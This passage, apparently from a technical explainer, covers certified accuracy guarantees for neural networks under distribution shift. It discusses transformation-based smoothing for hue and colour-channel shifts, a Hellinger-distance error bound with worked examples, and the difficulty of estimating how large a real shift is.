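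Natural shifts are usually too large for this certificate when measured by pixel distance. Brightening every entry of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it 5.5 in L2. Even with σ = 1, the bound allows accuracy to fall by 99 points for a shift of that size. Kumar and colleagues therefore measure some shifts by the settings of an image transformation and add noise to those settings. For changes in hue, they rotate all hues by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. An image and its hue-shifted version then produce the same distribution of noisy copies, so ψ is zero. The certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.9 percent for hue shifts of any size. Showing the network one randomly chosen colour channel gave a certified accuracy of 87.1 percent for any rescaling of the red, green and blue channels.

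Certifying the whole distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples, at 99.9 percent confidence. But if a shift includes anything other than the chosen transformation, such as a new object or a different camera angle, its distance is infinite and the certificate does not apply.

### Certifying accuracy by Hellinger distance

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, compare how often each example occurs instead of how far it moves. If p(z) and q(z) are the probabilities of example z before and after the shift, the Hellinger distance H satisfies

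H² = 1 − the sum of √(p(z) q(z)) over all z,

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no examples in common.

The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, because their squares add up to 1. Two distributions are therefore separated by an angle θ, where cos θ = 1 − H². If a classifier's original error rate is e, the original distribution is at an angle φ from the nearest one on which it makes no errors, where sin² φ = e. In the worst case the angles add, and the bound on the error rate is equivalent to

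sin²(φ + θ),

as long as the two angles add up to at most 90 degrees. For an error rate of 10 percent and H = 0.1, the angles are 18.4 and 8.1 degrees, and the error rate after the shift is at most 20 percent.

The calculation needs only the classifier's error rate on a sample, with an allowance for sampling error, so it works for networks of any size. Weber and colleagues applied it to EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet classifier, and to language models. They also built a digit data set in which colour predicted the class in training, but the colours were swapped in testing. On mixtures of training and test images, the bound was close to the measured error. This is an ideal case, because for a classifier that is always right on the training colours and always wrong on the swapped ones, the bound exactly equals the share of swapped images. On artificial data with small networks, the Hellinger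 bound was also tighter than Sinha and colleagues' certificate and a Lipschitz bound, both of which loosened as the networks grew.

The Hellinger distance, H, has the opposite weakness to W₁. Moving 0.3 percent of the three-neuron network's data by 100 gives an H of only 0.04, and the bound correctly allows an error rate of 0.3 percent. But moving all the data from 0.2 to 0.201 gives an H of 1 and no guarantee, even though none of the network's answers change.

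### How large is a real shift?

All these guarantees require an upper limit on the size of the shift, which is seldom known in advance. One exception is when only the class frequencies change and each class looks the same as before, because H then depends only on those frequencies. If two equally common classes change to 90 and 10 percent, H is 0.325. For a classifier with a 10 percent error rate, the bound is then 50 percent. The actual error rate after this shift cannot exceed 18 percent, because the original error rate limits each class's error rate to 20 percent. The bound is very loose here because it covers every shift with the same H, including ones that change how the classes look.

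If only the inputs change and each keeps its correct label, one could in principle estimate H from unlabelled data, though Weber and colleagues describe this as largely an open problem. Estimating a Wasserstein distance from samples is also difficult in high dimensions. Bai and colleagues cite a bound on the average distance between a sample of N examples and the population it was drawn from. The bound shrinks only as N^(−1/n), where n is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072, so halving the bound would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images. Real photographs don't vary freely in every dimension, so the actual distance may shrink faster.

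Unlabelled data can show that a shift is large more easily than that it is small. If the average output of a 1-Lipschitz network is 0.4 on the old inputs and 0.9 on the new ones, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality implies that W₁ is at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. This can show that a certificate for shifts of up to 0.3 does not apply. A small difference cannot confirm that the certificate does apply, because another 1-Lipschitz function might give a larger difference. Unlabelled data also cannot show whether the correct answers have changed, because those answers can change while the inputs stay the same.

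Some guarantees rely on a test of the new inputs instead of the assumed limit. The algorithm in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) checks whether the new inputs' moments (averages of powers and products of the entries) are close to those of a reference distribution. If the inputs pass, only a limited number of them can lie outside the region where the paper's polynomial approximation of the network is accurate. Such a test would easily detect the shift that moves 0.3 percent of the three-neuron network's data by 100, because that shift raises the average squared input from 0.04 to about 30.
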